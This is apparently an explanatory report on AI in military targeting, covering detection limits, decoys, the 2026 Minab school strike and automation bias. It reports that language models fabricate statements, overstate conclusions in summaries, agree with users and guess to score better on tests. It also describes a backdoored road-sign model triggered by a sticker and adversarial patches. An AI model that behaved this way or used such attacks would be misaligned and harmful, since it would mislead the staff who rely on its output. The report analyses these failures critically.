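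One line pair takes at least two pixels. A launcher 3 meters wide covers 10 pixels, or five pairs, in an image with 30-centimeter pixels. By Johnson's measure, an observer could probably tell that it was a launcher but not which model. With 60-centimeter pixels, the launcher covers two and a half pairs, and the observer would see a vehicle of unknown type. Trained models don't process images exactly as people do and can also use color and surroundings, but they can't recover detail the sensor never recorded. A high-confidence label on a blurred vehicle is therefore partly a guess from context.

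### Camouflage and decoys

An enemy can create distribution shift on purpose. Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the sensor undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded, although any human guard would have noticed them. The test was small and the system is now old, but it shows that a model trained only on people walking upright can miss people who move or look different.

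Decoys, by contrast, cause false detections by looking like real targets. Ukraine built wooden copies of its American HIMARS rocket launchers in 2022, and within weeks Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them, Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post. The public doesn't know whether software or people picked those targets. A detector trained on the shape of a launcher would probably mark a good copy, as the algorithm in the 2020 American exercise did with an inflatable tank.

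If the enemy adds 50 good decoys to the 10,000 objects in the worked example, the detector marks about 45 of the decoys, and its precision falls from 31% to 24%. A thermal image would expose a plain wooden launcher because it has no warm engine. Decoy makers therefore add heaters and metal reflectors, so that the decoy also looks real in thermal and radar images.

A Ukrainian weapons maker quoted by Air Force Times considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". Vehicles moving in the open fit that description better than launchers whose crews have had weeks to hide them.

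Enemies also modify their equipment, which can make a model out of date. Pierson (2026), a former head of analysis at NGA, notes in *Sensing the Threat* that analysts often need to know only that an object is a tank, but that targeting can depend on whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. Pierson warns that models trained on a fixed set of images may quickly become obsolete for making such fine distinctions.

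### Deliberate manipulation

An attacker can also exploit the way a model processes images. In one experiment, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google changed the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for people to see. The model labeled the original a panda with 58% confidence and the altered copy a gibbon with 99% confidence. The researchers had full access to the model and the digital file, which an army hiding its launchers would rarely have.

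An attacker can use a printed pattern to fool a detector without access to the image file. In 2019 researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium designed a patch that, when held in front of the body, cut a detector's success at finding people to about a quarter of normal. The camera in that test was close to the person, but in a satellite image with 30-centimeter pixels, a patch 40 centimeters wide would fill little more than one pixel. To hide a vehicle from a satellite, an attacker would have to cover much of it with the pattern.

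Tampering with the training data is harder to discover. In 2017, researchers at New York University trained a road-sign model to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs in more than 90% of cases when the stop signs carried a certain small sticker. The model behaved normally without the sticker, so a developer who tested it on ordinary images held back from training would have found nothing wrong.

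These laboratory results don't show how often anyone attacks military models. According to Toh and Ayoub, the armed forces can't protect every step in training the commercial models that the Pentagon has adopted, because companies train them outside the military's cybersecurity systems.

### Wrong labels and too few examples

Real image collections contain wrong labels, as in the invented example of fuel trucks labeled as launchers. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues examined ten widely used test collections in 2021 and estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The figure was at least 6% in ImageNet, a collection of photographs of everyday subjects such as dogs and teapots, which are easier to label than launchers in satellite images.

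Label errors do much more harm when the target is rare. Suppose labelers mark all 50 launchers in the worked example correctly but also mark 1% of the other 9,950 objects as launchers. They have labeled 99% of the objects correctly, yet two-thirds of the roughly 150 "launchers" in the training set are something else.

Training one Maven algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labeled images, according to The Economist's review. Such images become available irregularly in war, and armed forces have sometimes thrown them away. When the Maven team tried to build an algorithm to hunt submarines, it found that the hard drives on the navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

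Pierson adds that developers often can't get the images they need because different offices hold them at different levels of secrecy. Developers also need negative examples, pictures of things that resemble the target but aren't, because a model trained on thousands of pictures of launchers and none of fuel trucks hasn't had a chance to learn the difference.

Scarce data also makes test results uncertain. If developers have only 20 test images of a new launcher and the model finds it in 18, the measured recall is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly lie between 68% and 99%. Readers can't judge that uncertainty if a report gives the 90% without the number of images.

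### When the confidence score is wrong

Most worryingly, the program in the Air Force test estimated its success rate at 90% when the real rate was about 25%, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An officer who relied on that estimate would expect nine out of ten detections to be real missiles, when only two or three would be.

Researchers measure calibration by sorting detections into groups with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share of its detections that were correct. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. For the Air Force program, with all detections treated as a single group, the error was 65 percentage points.

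Neural networks can be overconfident even on familiar data. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues at Cornell University measured an average gap of 16.5 points between confidence and accuracy in a network that sorted pictures into 100 categories. They cut it to about 1.3 points with a simple correction called temperature scaling. A model produces a raw number for each label, then converts these numbers into scores. Temperature scaling divides the raw numbers by a constant before the conversion. If the raw numbers are 4 for "launcher" and 1 for "truck", the launcher's score is 0.95. Dividing both by 2 lowers it to 0.82. The model still chooses "launcher". The correction brings its scores closer to its actual accuracy but doesn't improve its answers.

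Developers choose the constant using images held back from training, so it suits conditions like those in the images. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google found in 2019 that calibration got worse as test data moved further from the training data, even for models that were well calibrated at first. A correction fitted in Afghanistan could therefore fail in the Philippines, where staff would most need a reliable score.

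Pierson writes that US intelligence has little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores or how a finished product should reflect a model's uncertainty. Without such rules, one analyst may treat a score of 0.8 as strong evidence and another may ignore it.

### Errors in language models

Language models invent fluent statements partly because of how developers score them. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers pointed out that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that declines to answer. They compared two of the company's models on hard factual questions. The older model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined. The newer one answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the other 52%. The older model would rank first on correct answers alone, but the newer one would be far safer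 for intelligence staff to use.

A language model has less need to guess when MSS retrieves records for it, but it can still leave out the warnings in them. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested ten models on nearly 5,000 summaries of scientific texts. The odds that a summary drew a broader conclusion than the evidence allowed were almost five times as high for the models as for human writers. Asking the models to be accurate tended to make the problem worse.

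The same habit could make a summary of an intelligence report claim something the analysts never wrote. Suppose they judge that a launcher has probably left its base (a 70% chance) and that, if it left, it probably went north (also 70%). The chance that it did both is 49%. A summary that reads "the launcher has left and moved north" would then state as fact something slightly more likely to be false than true.

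Language models also tend to agree with the person asking. GZERO Media (2026) reported in May that the US military knows about this problem, as well as invented statements and bias, but has no sufficient fix for any of them. Manson notes in the interview with Bateman that operators can tell a model to check its answer before showing it. But if the same model checks its answer using the same records, it may repeat its mistake.

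Few results on military tasks are public. In an Air Force experiment in 2025, an AI tool wrote ten plans of attack in about eight seconds, but not all were workable, according to Breaking Defense (2025). TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reports invented output in the service's tests. If, for example, three of ten plans are unworkable, staff have to find those three, and any claim about speed should include the time that takes.

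The best model in GEOBench-VLM, a 2024 academic test, answered 42% of multiple-choice questions about satellite images correctly, about twice the score from guessing. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is a poor guide to the accuracy of those in use in late 2026.

A good score on one task doesn't show that a system is reliable at others. Probasco and colleagues worry about products that companies advertise as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that can identify enemy units, analyze intelligence, draft plans and send orders to a drone. Because staff can ask for anything in plain English, they may soon give these products tasks that nobody has tested them on.

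### Do machines make fewer mistakes than people?

Supporters of military AI argue that human analysts are a poor standard to judge it against. One member of the Maven team told Manson, "The machine can't be worse than a human." Just before one American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. Maven's software detected the man in less than a second when the team ran the same video through it. In Somalia, an algorithm found a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Maven was not used in the 2021 US drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, and another member of the team later wrote that AI would have saved them.

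In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop looking carefully. A model applies the same test to every image, so rarity lowers its precision but not its recall. That makes it useful for the first search of a huge area, with people checking what it finds.

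The stories about the shepherd and the hidden man are weaker evidence because they include only successes. Manson told Hendrix that the early algorithms in Somalia marked almost everything on the screen. Software that marks everything will always find the shepherd, but it will also raise many false alarms. A fair comparison would give people and software the same images and count both their misses and their false alarms. The 2024 tank figures come closest to that, and they show soldiers doing better than the software.

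A soldier and a model together might still beat either alone. If the 84% and 60% are both recall, the soldier misses 16 tanks in 100 and the model misses 40. If their misses are unrelated, about six tanks in 100 escape both. The number missed by both would really be higher, because snow and camouflage hide tanks from both people and software. Someone would also still have to sort out the false alarms from both.

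Detecting more objects doesn't guarantee fewer wrongful deaths. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports the survivor's account that he and his two friends were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he told the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and better object detection would not have prevented the fatal mistake, which was about who was inside.

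Records of civilian deaths are another way to test these systems. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, compares the two years before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes in the first period and 153 in the second. Its minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, according to *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the investigation.

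The increase in strikes explains much of the rise. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a rise in the rate to 0.52 deaths per strike. Maven may have contributed to either change, but so may President Trump's decision earlier in 2017 to designate part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. The figures don't support the claim that AI reduced harm, nor do they show that it caused any. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the software from that of the looser rules.

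## What part did AI play in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike most likely happened because US officers relied on a database record about ten years out of date, from when the building belonged to a naval base. No public evidence shows that an AI model misidentified the school. But US military staff planned the day's strikes with the Maven Smart System (MSS), and news reports about an unreleased Pentagon review list too much trust in AI among several causes.

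Anyone can check the satellite images, the videos and the names of the dead. Most information about decisions inside the US military comes from anonymous officials, whose accounts differ on important points.

### A school beside a naval base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on the same block as buildings of the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. In satellite images from 2013, the school building lies inside the naval compound. By 2016 a fence separated the two, according to a New York Times article reprinted by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Later images also show three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls, and the watchtowers near the building are gone. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S.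 target list* (2026) dates the dividing wall to 2015 and notes that a play area is visible on Google Earth by 2017.

A clinic in the compound was also walled off from the base later, between 2022 and 2023, according to Brumfiel (2026), a correspondent for the American broadcaster NPR. Within days of the strike, an analyst told Brumfiel that US planners might not have updated their targets.

Staff could also have found the school without satellite images. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that archived copies of the school's website show it was next to the compound. Their news agency, Reuters, also found the school in Iranian business listings.

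Officials disagree about whether the base was still in use. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and directed the war, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. Minab's mayor said the military had moved out about 15 years earlier. Experts told the Post that being next to a military compound, or even inside one, doesn't make a school a legitimate target.

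### The record in the target database

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence for the US armed forces, maintains the official database of possible targets. Each site has a reference number and one agency responsible for keeping its record up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for the Minab site was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. When it is unclear which office is responsible, each may assume that the other has checked the record.

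The main database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s, and analysts still enter much of its information by hand. Its more automated successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a June 2026 Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times carried.

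That investigation found that an analyst had noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database.

The school was still coded as a military target when the DIA passed the target to Central Command, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the New York Times. Officers at Central Command then used the DIA's data to create the coordinates for the strike.

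Records like this one become less reliable with age, even if they were correct at first. If one site in a hundred changed its use each year, about 10% of the records would be wrong after ten years without an update. The true rate in Iran is unknown, but old records are common. The Bloomberg investigation found that some US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or even 20 years old.

The DIA's priorities made such an error more likely at a naval site. According to the Times, the agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and had historically given Iran's navy less attention. President Trump then made the navy one of the main targets of the war, so officers urgently needed the DIA's records on it.

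None of this explains how several reviews missed a school, but a pseudonymous blogger, dolos, offers a possible answer. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, dolos assumes that the compound had a single reference number, with separate aiming points for the buildings inside it, and that planners copied all of them into a contingency plan for war with Iran. In *Oops we did it again*, a post about another strike, dolos suggests that reviewers of such a site check one large rectangle drawn around the compound, see that the base is still there, and mark the record "no change", although one corner has become a school. This is conjecture, but it fits the report that staff reviewed the building without updating its record.

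### How an old record can look new

An officer looking at an MSS map might see a target symbol based on a 2013 record, placed over last week's satellite image and beside a box that a vision model drew this morning. All three look equally current unless the display shows a date for each.

Exact coordinates make the record more convincing. The officer zooms in and finds a two-story building where the record puts one. That confirms the building's position but not its use, and at Minab the recorded use was wrong.

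When staff copy a record from the database to a war plan, then to a target list and finally to a strike order, each new document looks like another approval, even if nobody has checked the record again. A detection repeated in another unit's report can similarly look like independent confirmation.

No picture of what Central Command's staff saw for the Minab site is public, so the display's part in this error is unproven. The same kind of error can happen without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered "as our workforce has been spread thin".

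### Warnings before the strike

Central Command's staff had reason to doubt their records on Iran. CNN reported on 7 July that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency". Three anonymous sources told CNN that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

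Yuan (2026), in a Chinese-language summary of the CNN report for the state news agency Xinhua, adds that both MIDB and MARS showed that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Under pressure from Pentagon leaders to produce targets quickly, analysts first updated the records of those that most directly threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority targets, including the Minab site, still had old records when the war began. Xinhua serves a government that opposes the United States, so these details need confirmation from a less partisan source, but they agree with The New Arab's summary where the two overlap.

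The analysts' order of work, with launchers first and fixed buildings last, made sense for protecting US forces, because a launcher can move and fire while a building stays where it is. But a building's use can change, and children are more likely to be in a building in a town than at a launcher in the desert.

If the databases carried the same warning for targets across Iran, officers couldn't have used it to tell which site had become a school. The 2019 note identified the site but was in the wrong system.

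US procedure also includes an optional check called target vetting, in which staff examine the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but the Bloomberg investigation could not establish whether it vetted them. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

### The strike and its victims

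The school was closing when the missiles hit. After news of the first attacks on Iran, the staff had called parents to collect their children, and some were waiting outside. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45 a.m., but witnesses and several Iranian news outlets put it at about 11:20. Airwars (2026) counts at least two missiles, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three in rapid succession and puts the number of pupils present at between 170 and 264.

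Estimates of the death toll range from 156 to 182. Airwars has named at least 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April, Minab's prosecutor reduced Iran's official total from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a fetus. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) had reported at least 165 deaths in March, and in July Stewart and Ali cited Iranian officials for a toll of more than 175. That same month, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182. That total may come from a mix-up, since 168 was Iran's earlier figure for everyone killed. Airwars's count is the most reliable because it names each person and its researchers looked for sources outside the government.

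The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. A video verified by the Times shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. Officials familiar with the military's preliminary inquiry also said US forces were responsible. Trump disagreed as late as 24 June, saying "I don't think it was us." By June, according to Airwars, the US had not formally admitted causing civilian harm but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base.

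### The inquiries

The US military normally assesses the results of a strike in three stages. Analysts finished the first two within a week, and CNN's sources said the results indicated that the US had hit the school. In the third stage, DIA analysts usually study all the available imagery and other intelligence, but nobody had ordered that stage by early July. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation had replaced it because investigators needed to be independent of the agencies involved in the strike. One of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

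The separate investigators interviewed people involved in the strike and gave their findings to Central Command in April. Only a handful of officers could read the interview material, according to CNN, although it might have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. The official said the delay since April was because the failures went back years and needed further study.

In July more than two dozen senators asked the Pentagon to publish an unclassified account. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing. On 18 September a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that the school had been the intended point of impact. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime.

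On the same day, Bloomberg published new details from the Pentagon's review, again from unnamed officials, who spoke of a "cascade of preventable failures". Bloomberg also mentioned cuts to civilian-protection staff and less time to compile targets. The Russian daily Vedomosti (2026) summarized the causes as outdated intelligence, late updates of satellite images and too much trust in AI. Kalinin (2026), in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, also named old data, satellite images and Maven.

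The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late September. On 17 November, the legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum began *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026), a study of whether the strike had broken international humanitarian law, based on the evidence available to them.

### Did people or AI cause the error?

The first detailed accounts attributed the strike to human error. In March, officials told the Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing software were at fault. They thought this unlikely and described the strike as a human error of a kind common in war.

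A week later, Albergotti (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by the news outlet Semafor. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told Albergotti that the compound had probably been on a target list compiled over decades. They said the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and this one was fixed and already known. People would normally have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images.

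Albergotti's sources make it unlikely that a vision model found the building and misread it. Their account is weaker on what happened in the last two days, because it describes the usual procedure, not what reviewers did with this target, and because it was published months before the reports of ignored warnings. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made the same mistake, because it can take in more information than people can. That is true only if someone gives the software the right images and records and has it compare them.

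The Post gives MSS a larger role, reporting that it suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked targets by importance as staff planned the war. Two people familiar with its use said that pairing it with Anthropic's language model Claude sped up the campaign. The Times reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets and that officers at Central Command produced the coordinates for this strike. Both accounts could be right if MSS displayed the DIA's record and officers took the coordinates from it. A former senior defense official warned the Post against assuming that Maven or Claude was involved, and said he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

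MSS could have affected the strike even if the target came from an old list. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said staffs also used MSS during the war to choose units, weapons and lines of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

In April the law professor Crootof (2026) argued in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the real problem was how the Pentagon chose targets. She compares Minab with the 2015 strike on a hospital in Afghanistan and the 2021 strike in Kabul, both of which killed civilians after people misread the evidence. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of the civilian harm in Afghanistan. She thinks bad data probably led to the Minab strike, and that AI lets staffs act on bad data faster and with more confidence. She puts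 responsibility on the people who decided how to use the software and how much checking to require, but she doesn't clear the software itself.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also argues that asking whether an AI system misidentified the school is too narrow. It says AI can make existing failures larger and more permanent by changing the conditions in which officers and lawyers make judgments. This is plausible for a campaign that hit roughly 1,000 targets on its first day. To test it, investigators would need to know how long people spent on each target and what they checked, and compare that with earlier wars.

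These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because "AI was to blame" can mean several things. The table gives the evidence for each meaning.

| Possible role of AI | Evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A vision model mistook the school for a military building | None reported; officials said in March that new technology was an unlikely cause | Unlikely |
| MSS recommended the site or gave it a high rank | The Post says MSS suggested and ranked targets in general; MSS's output for this site is not public | Unknown |
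| Faster planning left too little time to check old records | Anonymous officials describe pressure for targets and records that analysts had no time to update | Likely, though political pressure also shortened the time |
| Staff trusted the software's output too much | Bloomberg's report on the unreleased review | Plausible, but based on anonymous officials |
| Staff didn't use software that could have found the error | Albergotti's sources say image comparison was available on request | Likely, since a flagged change should have led to a closer look |

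The claim of excessive trust is the hardest to assess without the review. It could mean that officers accepted a ranking without questioning it or looking at the site, or that they misunderstood the software and assumed it had already checked the age of the records. These two mistakes would need different remedies.

### What the public still doesn't know

Reports differ on how the US had labeled the building. The Times reported that it was listed as a military target, a label left over from the naval base. One person familiar with the strike told the Post that the US had identified the building as a factory, while another said that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list. An Iranian news agency's description of the complex includes a workshop making furniture and household appliances, so "factory" might be a confused reference to that workshop. If so, the record had a second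 error, unrelated to the old base.

The origin of the target is also unclear. It may have been on US target lists for years, but planners added hundreds of sites in the weeks before the war, and the Post could not determine whether this was one of them. Many targets came from Israeli intelligence. Israel says it checked and found no connection between its forces and the strike.

Investigators were also examining the NGA's work. When the DIA's data is old, officers are supposed to verify the target with NGA images. Nobody has said publicly whether officers asked for such images in this case, what the images showed, or who gave the final approval.

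### Which change would have stopped the error?

Any of several changes might have saved the school. Each could also have failed.

| Change | Why it might have worked | How it could have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Link the 2019 tool to the target database | An analyst had already flagged the changes | Nobody reads the note or changes the label |
| Block strikes on records that need re-checking | The Minab record was out of date | Commanders override the block, or a hurried reviewer marks "no change" |
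| Make target vetting compulsory | Staff would have to examine the intelligence again | They repeat the mistake of earlier reviewers |
| Compare old and new satellite images automatically | The wall, entrances and sports field were visible | The older image is too recent, or the software looks only for new buildings |
| Compare targets with public maps and listings | The school had a website and a business listing | The listing is missing, wrong or in the wrong place |

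Newer images alone might not have prevented the strike. The Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. By then the school had its own entrances and a play area, which someone looking closely at the image could have noticed. The failure therefore involved how people interpreted the image as well as its age.

An automatic comparison would have needed an image from before the separation, such as the one from 2013. The conversion was already complete by 2019, so software comparing an image from that year with one from 2026 would have found little change at the school. A basketball court is 28 by 15 meters, or about 93 by 50 pixels in an image with 30-centimeter pixels, so software could detect a painted field of that size if it were trained to look for one. The change-detection model that Moubane tested marks only buildings that appear or disappear,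 and the school building had done neither.

Checking targets against public maps and listings would have addressed the actual error, which concerned what the building was used for. Some targeting experts have proposed an automatic check against services such as Google Maps, with a person examining any mismatch, according to The Decoder. The work would have been manageable. Suppose 5% of the first day's 1,000 or so targets had a school, clinic or place of worship listed within 50 meters, and an analyst needed 20 minutes to examine each one. That would take about 17 hours. Even if the check flagged half the targets, 21 analysts could examine them all in one eight-hour day.

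If a target matches a school in a public listing, the strike should stop until a named person has resolved the discrepancy. The match shouldn't remove the target automatically, because public listings contain errors and an enemy could invent a school to protect a base. Officers reportedly bypassed general warnings about old data before this war. They would have found it harder to ignore a message that a school was listed at the exact place they meant to hit.

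This change is the most likely of all to have prevented the strike, provided that nobody could skip it. Ordinary software can compare two lists of coordinates, so the change would not have required advanced AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

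## Do commanders and analysts trust AI output too much?

Experiments with soldiers haven't found the blind trust that many critics expect. When an AI gave West Point cadets wrong advice, they followed it about one time in twelve. Israeli military personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than from software. The clearest cases of too much trust come from units that were ordered and trained to rely on a machine. Nobody has published data on how often officers accept wrong AI output during a war.

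### Too much trust and too little

People show automation bias when they rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. An error of commission is acting on wrong output, as when an officer orders a strike on a fuel truck because a model labeled it a launcher. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. In the earlier example with a confidence threshold of 0.9, half the launchers were missing from the map. A commander who sent trucks through that area because the map looked empty would make this second error.

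The opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output when one should have followed it. An analyst who dismisses a correct launcher alert because the software was wrong yesterday may be making this mistake.

How often people agree with a machine doesn't show whether they trust it too much or too little. Accepting 95 of 100 alerts is sensible if 95 are correct and reckless if only 40 are. Researchers also need to know how often the machine was right and what other information the person had, and they rarely know either for real military operations.

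### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defense system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire at them without human input. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members, according to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had classified one aircraft as a missile attacking its radar and the other as a ballistic missile. The radio system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves had also performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.

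The Patriot crews had learned to trust the software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode, and critics said the training emphasized rote drills over judgment. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and the person responsible for preventing mistaken attacks made an error of commission by confirming an attack on a wrongly identified aircraft.

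Automatic fire makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when a crew has only seconds to react. But Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which matches Breaking Defense's count of two in 11. The other nine, all missile engagements, succeeded or probably did. Trusting the software therefore worked most of the time, which helps explain why crews kept doing it.

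Experts disagree about the main cause. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, blamed training. He wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". *Machine Failing* (2024) blames Patriot's development, in which contractors wrote software at a distance from the soldiers who would use it, and argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented the computer malfunction. Both can be right, because bad software accounts for the wrong classifications and poor training helps explain why a crew would accept one. The Defense Science Board found fault with the software, the displays and the operating rules.

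### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite this in *What is Human in Judgment?* as an example of harm from algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output.

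The official inquiry supports only part of that account. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reported that the sensor data were accurate and that the airliner was climbing when a crew member told the captain it was descending. Admiral William Crowe, then the top US military officer, added that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. People had to decide that, so although the crew misread or overlooked accurate data, they had no identification from the computer to reject.

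Aegis may even have helped to mislead them. Cox (2018), director of the Navy's historical office, explains in his history *The Fog of War* that the captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474. By then the computer had given that number to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman and was tracking the airliner under a different number, so the captain received accurate information about the wrong aircraft. An operator had also picked up a military identification signal, probably from a fighter on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and matched it to the airliner.

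The captain of the Vincennes had less than five minutes to decide while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The inquiry suggested that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. People who expected an attack interpreted each new signal as part of one.

The captain of another ship tracking the flight, USS Sides, concluded that it was an airliner. But he assumed that the Aegis radar on Vincennes gave a better picture than his own and didn't pass on his assessment, which is closer to automation bias than to aversion.

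Clear military cases of people wrongly rejecting AI output are hard to find, partly because they leave little trace. If an analyst dismisses a correct alert about a mobile launcher, the launcher drives away and nobody investigates. Rejecting output can also be good judgment, as when analysts stopped using Maven's flickering early software, which was often wrong.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested for both mistakes in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians had all attended university and were 25 or younger.

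Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

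The researchers counted mistakes only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The table covers the rounds with AI advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

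The adjusted rates are about twice as high because they cover only the rounds with wrong advice. The 3.9% also includes rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. If half of the cadets' 516 rounds had wrong advice, they made 20 errors in 258 rounds, or 7.8%. The same calculation for the civilians gives 143 errors in 796 rounds, or 18%. The adjusted rates also allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI, but this changed the result very little.

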